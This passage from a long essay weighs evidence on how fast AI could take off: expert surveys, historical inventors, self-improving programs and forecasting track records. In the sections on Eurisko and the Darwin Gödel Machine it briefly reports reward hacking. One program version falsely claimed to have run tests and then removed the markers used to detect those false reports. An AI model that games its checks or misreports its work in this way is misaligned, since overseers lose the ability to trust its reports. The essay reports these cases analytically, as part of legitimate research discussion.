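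The answers to Müller and Bostrom's survey depended heavily on whom they asked. Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field that aims at human-level AI, were the most confident. The most-cited AI researchers and members of the Greek AI association were the least confident. About two thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise. Fisher and Severini note that people who answer a survey about human-level AI are also likely to be those who already find the subject worth thinking about. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom then relied on surveys like this one to argue that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century.

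The newest large survey with a comparable question is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some of the team had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

| Who answered | Chance of far superhuman AI within 2 years of human-level AI | Within 30 years |
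|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, 2012 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association, 2013 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited AI researchers, 2013 | 5% | 50% |
| Authors at leading AI conferences, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| Authors at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

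All the figures are medians. A fast takeoff, as usually defined, lasts months at most, so the typical respondent presumably gave it a lower probability than the two-year figure.

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Grace and colleagues defined the starting point as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's standard of matching a typical person in most professions. AI that meets the stricter definition has less left to improve before it is vastly better than people, so one might expect higher probabilities from Grace and colleagues' respondents. But the two-year figure for 2023 is the same as Müller and Bostrom's, and the thirty-year figure is lower. This may be because the surveys asked different people, or because many respondents use 10 percent to mean "unlikely but possible" without working out how far AI would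 have to improve.

In 2022, AI researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, that date was 2047. Their median answers on takeoff speed hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. Researchers evidently treated recent progress as evidence about when AI would match people, but as little evidence about what would happen next. In 2023, 60 percent also said that their own area had advanced faster in the second half of their time working in it, while only 17 percent said the first half.

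Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about a version of the intelligence explosion argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median researcher gave this argument "about even" odds of being broadly correct.

The strongest reason to doubt these answers is that two similar questions in the same survey produced very different dates. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the first group gave even odds by 2047 and the second by 2116. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the 69-year gap, though the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs. A skilled judgment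 shouldn't depend this much on the wording of the question, and takeoff is harder to judge than either date.

More recent surveys have focused on other questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, most forecasts by 339 experts fell far short of company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent. The institute's later *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a round of questions about when human-level AI will arrive, what might delay it, and when a scenario of rapid progress might come true.

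### What researchers disagree about

Fisher and Severini trace disputes about AI's future to three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether machines can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how far ahead people can usefully predict technology, and whether new ideas will outpace the bottlenecks that complex technology creates.

Kurzweil had a long dispute with Theodore Modis, a forecaster who supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book. Kurzweil fitted exponential curves to technological progress, while Modis fitted S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. The early parts of the two curves look alike, so the data couldn't show which man was right. S-curves could mislead too. In 2005 Modis used one to suggest that internet use would level off at about 72 percent of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

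A podcast that Lambert discusses supports Fisher and Severini, because it shows that people who largely agree about today's technology can still disagree about how soon it will transform their own work. Three AI researchers spent an hour on how current methods work, and Lambert agreed with most of what they said, but their forecasts surprised him. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill expected this to take five to ten years, because researchers would still have to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next.

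But evidence could help settle some of the disagreement. O'Neill's reason is a claim about what slows researchers down, which companies could measure. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 15 people distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because even experts can't tell beforehand which ideas will. The student said an AI would show real progress if it proposed a new method for the later stages of training and showed that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tests like this can settle disputes about what AI can do in research.

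### Why agreement counts for less than it seems

If 25 researchers at one company all expect a fast takeoff, their views should count as fewer than 25 independent pieces of evidence. They use the same models, hear the same talks and argue with the same colleagues, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Participants told Field and colleagues that people at their own institutions tended to think as they did.

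Statisticians can work out how much this matters for an average of numerical estimates. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, and that each person's error has the same variance, v, which measures how far their estimates tend to fall from the truth. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average has a variance of v/n. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), fewer of them cancel out, and the variance of the average is:

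v × (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

A group of m independent people would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would do as well as the original group:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, 25 people count as 25/13, or about two, independent judges. The table gives the formula's results for a group of 25 and a group of 1,324, the number of people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by 2 August.

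| Assumed correlation (ρ) | Value of 25 people | Value of 1,324 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1,324 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

All these values of ρ are assumptions, because nobody can measure how strongly researchers' errors about takeoff are correlated until a takeoff has shown what the errors were. But the table shows that even a weak correlation makes a large group far less informative than its size suggests. A group of any size is at most as informative as 1/ρ independent judges.

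A group whose errors are correlated can still be right. Colleagues may agree because they have all seen the same excellent evidence, in which case their view is well founded. But that evidence counts only once, however many of them have seen it. The same goes for doubts that academics learned from one another, so the numbers of believers and doubters in a study like Field and colleagues' are weak evidence of who is right.

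People with different backgrounds add more to an average than similar colleagues do. Three people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 are worth 3/1.4, or about 2.1, independent judges, which is slightly more than 25 colleagues at a correlation of 0.5. Field and colleagues asked participants to recommend someone who might disagree with them, which probably lowered the correlation in their sample. Fisher and Severini want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate about AI, and the formula supports including them, since they are unlikely to share AI researchers' mistakes. But the formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate on their own. A historian who knows very little about AI research may make errors that are independent but much larger, and so add little to the average.

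## Inventors and builders of self-improving programs

Inventors get quick, clear feedback, but mostly on whether a device works. They can test a wing or a circuit many times in a week, but few live through more than one or two breakthroughs in their field. They therefore get little practice at predicting when the next breakthrough will come, and even less at predicting what it will lead to. This limits how well their work prepares them to forecast a takeoff, even though working on things that have never existed may seem better preparation than work in a settled field. Narayanan made a similar point about researchers in September 2026: they notice at once when they get more done, but no one can tell until later how much real progress they made.

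### Flight

In 1908 Wilbur Wright admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. According to Quotewise, Wilbur said the mistake shocked him so much that he had since distrusted himself and "avoided all predictions".

The brothers had spent part of the summer of 1901 testing a glider at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Its wings produced about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, and it sometimes swung the opposite way from what Wilbur intended. They went home thinking they had failed. But in September, in a speech to engineers in Chicago published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wright (1901) said that the main problem left was balancing and steering a machine in the air, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone solved it.

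Within a few weeks, Wright had given a date for human flight that was wrong by decades and a largely correct account of the obstacles. He had practice at diagnosing problems with gliders but none at predicting when people would fly. That autumn the brothers tested about 200 small wings in a homemade wind tunnel, where they could see within minutes how each shape performed, and their next glider flew well.

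Wright's recollection is imprecise. In another account he remembered saying that people would not fly in his lifetime, and he gave both versions after he had flown. The brothers were also wrong about the effects of their invention. Orville wrote in 1917 that they had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible.

### The chain reaction

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Times reported the speech the next day. In 1932, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the apparatus consumed much more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right that this method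 was not a source of power, but wrong to extend that conclusion to every other method.

The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London, was annoyed by it, and soon thought of a way around the difficulty. Neutrons, which another of Rutherford's colleagues had discovered in 1932, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself. Szilard had done almost no experiments in nuclear physics, but he had an argument that other physicists could check. The gap in it was that he didn't know which element would work, and his first guess, beryllium, was wrong. In December 1938, after years of disappointing experiments, he was ready to give up his patent on the idea. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them.

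Early in 1939, before anyone had measured whether splitting uranium released more neutrons, Szilard's friend Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about a chain reaction. By Szilard's account, Fermi called it a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Few people had more experience of firing neutrons at uranium than Fermi. He had been doing it since 1934 and had split nuclei without realising it, because he thought he was making heavier elements. Within weeks, Fermi, Szilard and a group in Paris had all found evidence that each split released about two neutrons. Less than four years later, Fermi started a chain reaction in Chicago.

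Fermi's ten percent wasn't necessarily a bad forecast, since things with a ten percent chance do happen. But he learned the answer from a few weeks of measurement rather than from his long experience. He also based his accurate predictions about the pile in 1942 on measurements.

### The inventors nobody quotes

People mostly retell stories like these when the doubters turned out to be wrong. The United States spent about 15 years and a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled the work in 1961, and few people remember the engineers who had thought it hopeless. A collection of famous dismissals therefore can't show how often experts are wrong to dismiss something.

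The same selection makes inventors' confidence look more justified than it is. Suppose 1,000 inventors are each sure their device will work, and 50 are right. Journalists interview those 50, who truthfully say they always believed in their devices. Every published story then describes confidence followed by success, although only 5 percent of the confident inventors succeeded.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, is one of the inventors this selection leaves out. He had better reasons for confidence than most, because his unmanned steam-powered models had flown more than half a mile in 1896. The War Department gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person. It fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew. The larger machine put stresses on its structure that the models had not.

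### Musk's dates

Elon Musk has made several risky technical bets that paid off. His company SpaceX now routinely lands and reuses orbital rocket boosters, which critics had doubted a private company could do. Reducing Suffering quotes a reader of Tomasik's chart who trusted Musk particularly on the timelines of engineering projects.

Musk's predicted dates don't support this very well. In 2011 SpaceX planned to fly its Falcon Heavy rocket within about two years, but it first flew in 2018. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. In 2019 he expected a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year, but Tesla's service didn't begin until 2025, and it was small, with an employee in each car. He was also wrong in 2014 when he expected human-level AI within a few years.

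Musk has thus been much better at judging what his companies could build than when they would finish it. Rocket engineers learn within minutes whether a landing worked, and can change the design before the next attempt. A forecast of a completion date may take years to be proved wrong, and by then the project has usually changed too. Musk may not intend his dates as forecasts, since an ambitious deadline can motivate staff and attract investors. Comparing his earlier deadlines with what happened would give a better forecast than taking the latest one at face value. Even that comparison covers only projects that people carry out, not technology that designs its own successors.

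### Eurisko

A few programmers come closer to direct experience of recursive self-improvement because they have built programs that improve themselves. The best-known early example is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It followed his program AM, which explored mathematics using about 240 rules of thumb. One rule was to take an operation on two things and see what happens when both are the same, which turns multiplication into squaring. AM rediscovered prime numbers this way, but then produced less and less of interest. Lenat thought its rules, which he had written for simple ideas about sets, didn't suit the ideas it had reached.

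Eurisko could change the rules as well. Lenat stored each rule in the same form as any other concept, so a rule could modify other rules or itself. Each rule had a worth score that rose when the rule led to something useful, and Eurisko spent more time on rules with high scores.

In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to enter a national tournament of a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. The program simulated battles overnight, and in the morning Lenat reviewed the results and discarded the less promising ideas. The resulting fleet consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. Experienced players thought it was ridiculous, but it beat all of them. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a new fleet. He gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko about 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone.

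Eurisko could also improve its scores without improving anything else. One rule it wrote soon reached almost the highest possible worth, because whenever another rule discovered something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. It took Lenat some time to find the cause.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown tried to explain the programs' successes and why they stalled. AM stored its ideas as short programs in Lisp, a programming language similar enough to mathematics that a small change to a short program often produced another meaningful idea. As the programs got longer, most changes produced nonsense. Rules of thumb were even harder to write in a form where small changes made sense, and Eurisko's more elaborate format only partly solved this.

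Lenat concluded that programs like Eurisko lacked the vast background knowledge people use to tell sensible ideas from silly ones. In 1984 he began to enter such knowledge by hand into Cyc, the database in which Hanson later placed too much hope. Lenat was arguably right about what was missing, since today's self-improving programs rely on language models that have absorbed an enormous amount of background knowledge. But those models learned it from text, without people entering it fact by fact. Few people had as much experience with self-improving programs as Lenat. He got prompt feedback that Eurisko was stalling, but he couldn't learn from it what would work instead.

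### Self-improving programs since 2025

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues describe a program they built that rewrites its own code. It starts as a simple programming assistant, a language model with a few tools. In each round, the program chooses one of its earlier versions, which proposes and writes a change to its own code. The new version then tries to solve real programming problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50 percent of the problems, up from 20 percent at the start. Its changes included better tools for editing files and a way to try several solutions and choose among them.

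That brought the program roughly level with the best publicly available human-designed assistants of its kind. The language model inside it, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. In the month the paper came out, Anthropic released a newer model that solved about 73 percent of the problems on a fuller version of the same test. Replacing the model seems to have improved performance more than 80 rounds of changes to the code around it did.

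Some versions of the program also repeated Eurisko's trick, falsely reporting that they had run tests. When the researchers rewarded the program for stopping this, one version removed the markers they used to detect false reports, and so got a perfect score without fixing the problem.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) went a step further by improving the training of the language model it used. AlphaEvolve has that model, Gemini, propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster. But that calculation was a small part of the training, so total training time fell by only 1 percent, which would be about a day in a three-month run.

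Newer systems can change the model as well as the code around it. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026) summarises one called SIA, from a group at Hexo Labs and Oxford, which changes both in a single loop and achieves gains that neither kind of change achieves alone. SIA uses an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to do the tasks, and this model gets better at them. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, directs the improvements and remains unchanged.

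| Program | What it could improve | What stayed outside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its concepts and rules of thumb | The format for storing them, and Lenat's morning reviews |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around its language model | The language model itself, and the choice of tests |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that a computer can score | The choice of problems, and most of Gemini's training |
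| SIA | A task-solving model and the code around it | The Claude model that directed the improvements |

Turing Post describes a similar limit in a 2026 study of AI agents that train other AI models. The agents could propose an idea, run the experiment and revise their next attempt, but they kept working within their original plan. They could try a different approach when a person pointed them towards it, so the researchers still did part of the job that Lenat had done in the mornings.

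### From small loops to a large one

Having watched several of these programs stall is relevant experience, but it doesn't favour either side much, even though it may well lead someone to expect AI research to stall in the same way. In each case, something important stayed outside the self-improvement loop, so both a person who expects a fast takeoff and a sceptic would predict the stall. They disagree about what happens once AI can improve everything that affects its abilities. The first expects the stalling to end, while the sceptic expects new obstacles to appear. If both gave a stall a 90 percent chance, observing one leaves the odds between their views unchanged.

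People can sometimes predict a large loop very well from small ones. Before Fermi built his pile in Chicago, he and his colleagues built a series of smaller ones in which the reaction always died away. From the first, at Columbia University in 1941, they worked out that k would be only 0.87 even in a pile of unlimited size, so they looked for purer materials and a better arrangement. Because they knew how neutrons escape from a pile and how the loss shrinks as the pile grows, they could learn this from failed reactions. Langley also scaled up from smaller aircraft, but he didn't understand well enough how the stresses would change. Builders of self-improving programs are closer to Langley's position, because no tested theory describes how a loop changes when its fixed parts start to improve too.

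Rounds of self-improvement also differ in length. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds took about four hours on average, while a round that includes training a large model takes months. Ord ties runaway growth to shrinking rounds, and adds that if they shrink towards zero fast enough, even improvements of a constant size are enough to produce it. Someone who has only built programs with short rounds has no experience to show whether months of training can be shortened.

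Builders could still look for the equivalent of k, which is how much each improvement adds to the program's ability to make the next one. Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison in which the original version always made the changes. The program did better when improved versions made them, so some of the gains carried over to later rounds. This comparison is more informative than the final score. The unchanged language model was probably the main limit, however, and if so, the carry-over was still too weak to prevent a plateau.

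### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam argues that the corresponding figure for AI research as a whole is far too low for an explosion. He worked at Microsoft for 13 years and was writing about the falling cost of solar power in 2011, well before most people understood how far it would fall. The economics writer Noah Smith published Naam's September 2026 essay on his blog and introduced him as one of the world's greatest futurists.

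Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to keep advancing extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he claims that even if AI did all the research, it would not set off a runaway process, because the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Below that strength, each improvement leads to a smaller one, so the feedback adds something and then dies away. For example, if a 10 percent improvement leads to another one fifth as large, and so on, the total is 10 + 2 + 0.4 + …, or 12.5 percent. If each improvement is one tenth as large as the last, the total is about 11.1 percent.

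The evidence comes largely from OpenAI. In his follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the relationship was steady, each doubling of tokens went with only about 7 percent more experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on research tasks much shorter than their coding test scores had suggested they could handle alone. Naam adds that AI companies have to spend ever more on training and on models' thinking time, and that Anthropic has described more powerful AI as key to maintaining the present pace.

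He doesn't think that enormous numbers of AI agents would get around this. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents helped solve many problems faster, but the benefit shrank very quickly on harder problems and sometimes seemed to disappear. This is an important objection to forecasts that count millions of AI researchers as if each added something new. But large groups of agents can sometimes solve very hard problems. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is widely credited to such a group.

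The OpenAI figures also have limits. The number of experiments depends on how many chips are available, which extra tokens don't change, and researchers may have used the tokens to choose better experiments. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) uses similar data to argue that AI is speeding up research. Over the summer of 2026, the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of AI work a day to over $7,000. Naam's complaint applies to this figure because it measures how much AI the researchers used, not what they achieved with it.

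Naam's weakest claim, as Smith (2026) summarises it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, was that there was no sign yet of acceleration. Less than six weeks after the essay came out, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and says that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. METR's estimate counts against Naam's claim, but it doesn't show that AI can keep speeding up its own progress. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of it costs more.

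Patel's main argument is that the returns could change quickly. In 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Someone who measured in 2023 how much new mathematics an extra million tokens produced would have found almost none, and would have been badly wrong to expect that to continue. Patel thinks AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works, which they can test. Many advances in AI also come from combining existing ideas. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

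The example of the transformer has the same weakness as stories about successful inventors. Once people know which combination worked, the path to it looks short, and they forget the equally plausible combinations that failed. AI may be able to try far more combinations than people can, but each trial at full scale still takes computing power. Mathematics is also an imperfect comparison, because solving one famous problem doesn't automatically make AI better at solving the next. Patel's examples are good evidence that AI could suddenly become excellent at research. Whether the feedback would then sustain itself depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, which Naam says he has tried to measure.

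A sudden improvement of that kind might be enough to fulfill Patel's prediction that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. That could happen even if Naam is right that the process won't run away. Smith, who calls himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion, thinks AI in 2040 will look godlike with or without one.

Naam's record of forecasting solar power gives some reason to take his analysis seriously. He had to judge how quickly a technology would improve as companies invested in it, which is similar to part of the AI question. But the price of solar panels had been falling fairly steadily for decades, and he was right to forecast that it would keep falling. A takeoff forecaster has to judge whether a trend will change when machines take over the work. Smith also singles out Naam's successes when praising him, and forecasters look infallible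 if only their successes are counted. Naam was sceptical of fast takeoff from at least 2014, before he had the data he now cites, so readers should judge his case by the data rather than by his intuition.

Naam makes his views easier to judge than most people in this debate do. He writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he "could well be next". In October he also listed the measurements people should track and predicted the outcome of a natural experiment using data Anthropic had just released, so that others can check whether he was right.

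## What forecasting track records show

Few readers can check Naam's calculations, but anyone will be able to look up whether his predictions came true. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why that matters in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
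- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including any qualifications they hold
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

Most of this evidence is of limited use for judging claims about takeoff. A layperson may not follow the arguments and may end up judging who debates more smoothly. Goldman warned that a large following adds no support if the followers only repeat what a leader told them. Nobody awards qualifications in takeoff forecasting, and critics can find a suspect motive for almost anyone in the debate.

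Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence, because people can often check them without any expertise. Most people can't follow how an astronomer calculates the date of the next eclipse, but they can see whether the sky goes dark that day.

Nobody can build a track record of forecasting AI takeoffs, because takeoffs, unlike eclipses, don't happen repeatedly. People instead point to track records on AI milestones, such as test scores and company revenues. Those records are good evidence about takeoff only if skill at predicting milestones carries over to predicting how fast AI would improve once it did AI research itself.

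### Milestones and takeoff speed

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) covers 421 people who predicted around the start of 2025 how AI would perform by the end of that year. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
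| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

People who expected such machines by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, with a small difference in favour of those who expected the machines later. A year of good data on AI progress therefore gave almost no evidence about which group was right about the longer run.

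One reason is that people can agree about test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about how soon AI will do whole jobs. Test scores are linked even less directly to takeoff speed, since people who agree on when AI will do whole jobs can still disagree about what happens next.

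A good record on milestones shows that a person can read trends, state honest probabilities and notice when they are wrong. Cotra came third among the 421, which is a reason to listen to her on how soon AI will acquire particular skills. Takeoff forecasters need to know what AI can do before they can work out how much it will speed up research. But her third place doesn't show that her estimate of the returns to research is any better than that of whoever came 300th.

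### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to connect short-term accuracy with long-term judgment, from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, along with 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasts, mostly about world politics (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

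According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions could be scored.

The scores appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

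| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

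The specialists did better on all four questions, but all four depended heavily on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so they were closer to a single question. The results would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but the olympiad question alone favours them by less than 4 to 1.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The specialists' lead had shrunk because of their errors on climate technology, where they again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The specialists' forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. So the AI specialists may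 have been more accurate partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI did progress fast.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules suited the many questions about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend. This makes it hard to use the tournament to choose a takeoff forecaster, because people who disagree about takeoff disagree about whether the trend will continue.

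The institute wanted to know whether accurate forecasters held distinctive views on long-term risks to humanity, but the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. For now, asking the most accurate quarter of participants instead of the least accurate would not help someone decide whether to fear AI. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a weak connection, and the institute will be able to score more in 2030.

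### What the expert panel expected

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects forecasts about once a month. Many of the panel's experts don't build AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 expert respondents, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the rest were economists or staff of policy institutes.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI research, including how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert thought the best AI would solve 14 percent of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

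GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 problems, while the four best earlier models had each solved one. A reader pointed out that this jump was smaller than it looked, because the earlier models had solved three different problems between them. That is a fair warning about small tests, but the experts had still expected AI to take about five years to reach a score that it reached in a few weeks.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel and co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while experts were closer but still underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies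 passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

Company leaders erred the other way, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

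Todd's mistakes show that people can learn to forecast milestones. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the slower and faster trends. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Kahneman and Klein would expect this improvement, since he got clear results within months. But Todd learned only how quickly scores rise while people still run the research.

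In the panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, members updated their views on how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters who had also answered in 2025 had raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, close to the experts' earlier average of 7.86. The experts' average rose to 8.06. The median expert still expected human-level AI only by 2050. The forecasters' repeated errors on short-term questions are reason to suspect that this date is too late, but they don't show how fast AI would improve after reaching human level.

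### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for a bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried in 2021 to find something they could bet on. By then Christiano had taken over from Hanson as the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, although he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He proposed the test based on world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expected it to double within some four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before the machine itself, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already be very useful.

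Yudkowsky was willing to predict that a four-year doubling of world output would not come before a one-year doubling. But the prediction was useless as a bet, because he expected everyone to be dead by the time he could be paid. He described his main expectation as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Until the last moment, a world heading for his kind of takeoff could look just like one in which AI never had much effect.

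Yudkowsky also did not accept that gradual progress in the technology would count against him, because he thought people could always find a precursor afterwards. For example, an hour before Fermi's pile sustained a reaction, there was a pile that almost did. He thought an AI with 95 percent of the necessary ideas might have very little effect, just as chimpanzees share most of their brain design with people but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Regulators might also keep useful AI off the market, or an AI might hide what it could do, and in either case its abilities would have no visible effect on the economy.

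Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI companies try hard to make AI useful. He argued that they would find any easy improvement early, leaving no large store of unused ability for a sudden breakthrough to release. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives the comparison with chimpanzees little weight because of this argument.

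In a later exchange, another researcher told Christiano that the theory of fast takeoff doesn't predict how much money today's AI will make, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays. Christiano answered that people who expect a fast takeoff can't avoid making predictions about the years before it, because they are also saying that weaker AI won't transform the world first. If they won't say how much weaker AI can achieve, he argued, nothing it achieves will count against their view. He thought that AI's growing revenue should make people more doubtful of a sharp divide between today's AI and the kind that matters.

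The other researcher had a good answer to part of this. Everyone had long expected AI to become a billion-dollar industry, so reaching that size didn't favour either side. Christiano had predicted a transformed economy, which was a much bolder claim, and that had not happened.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually agreed to bet on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano wrote up the bet in February 2022. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more, and Christiano put it at 8 percent. They staked credit as forecasters rather than money.

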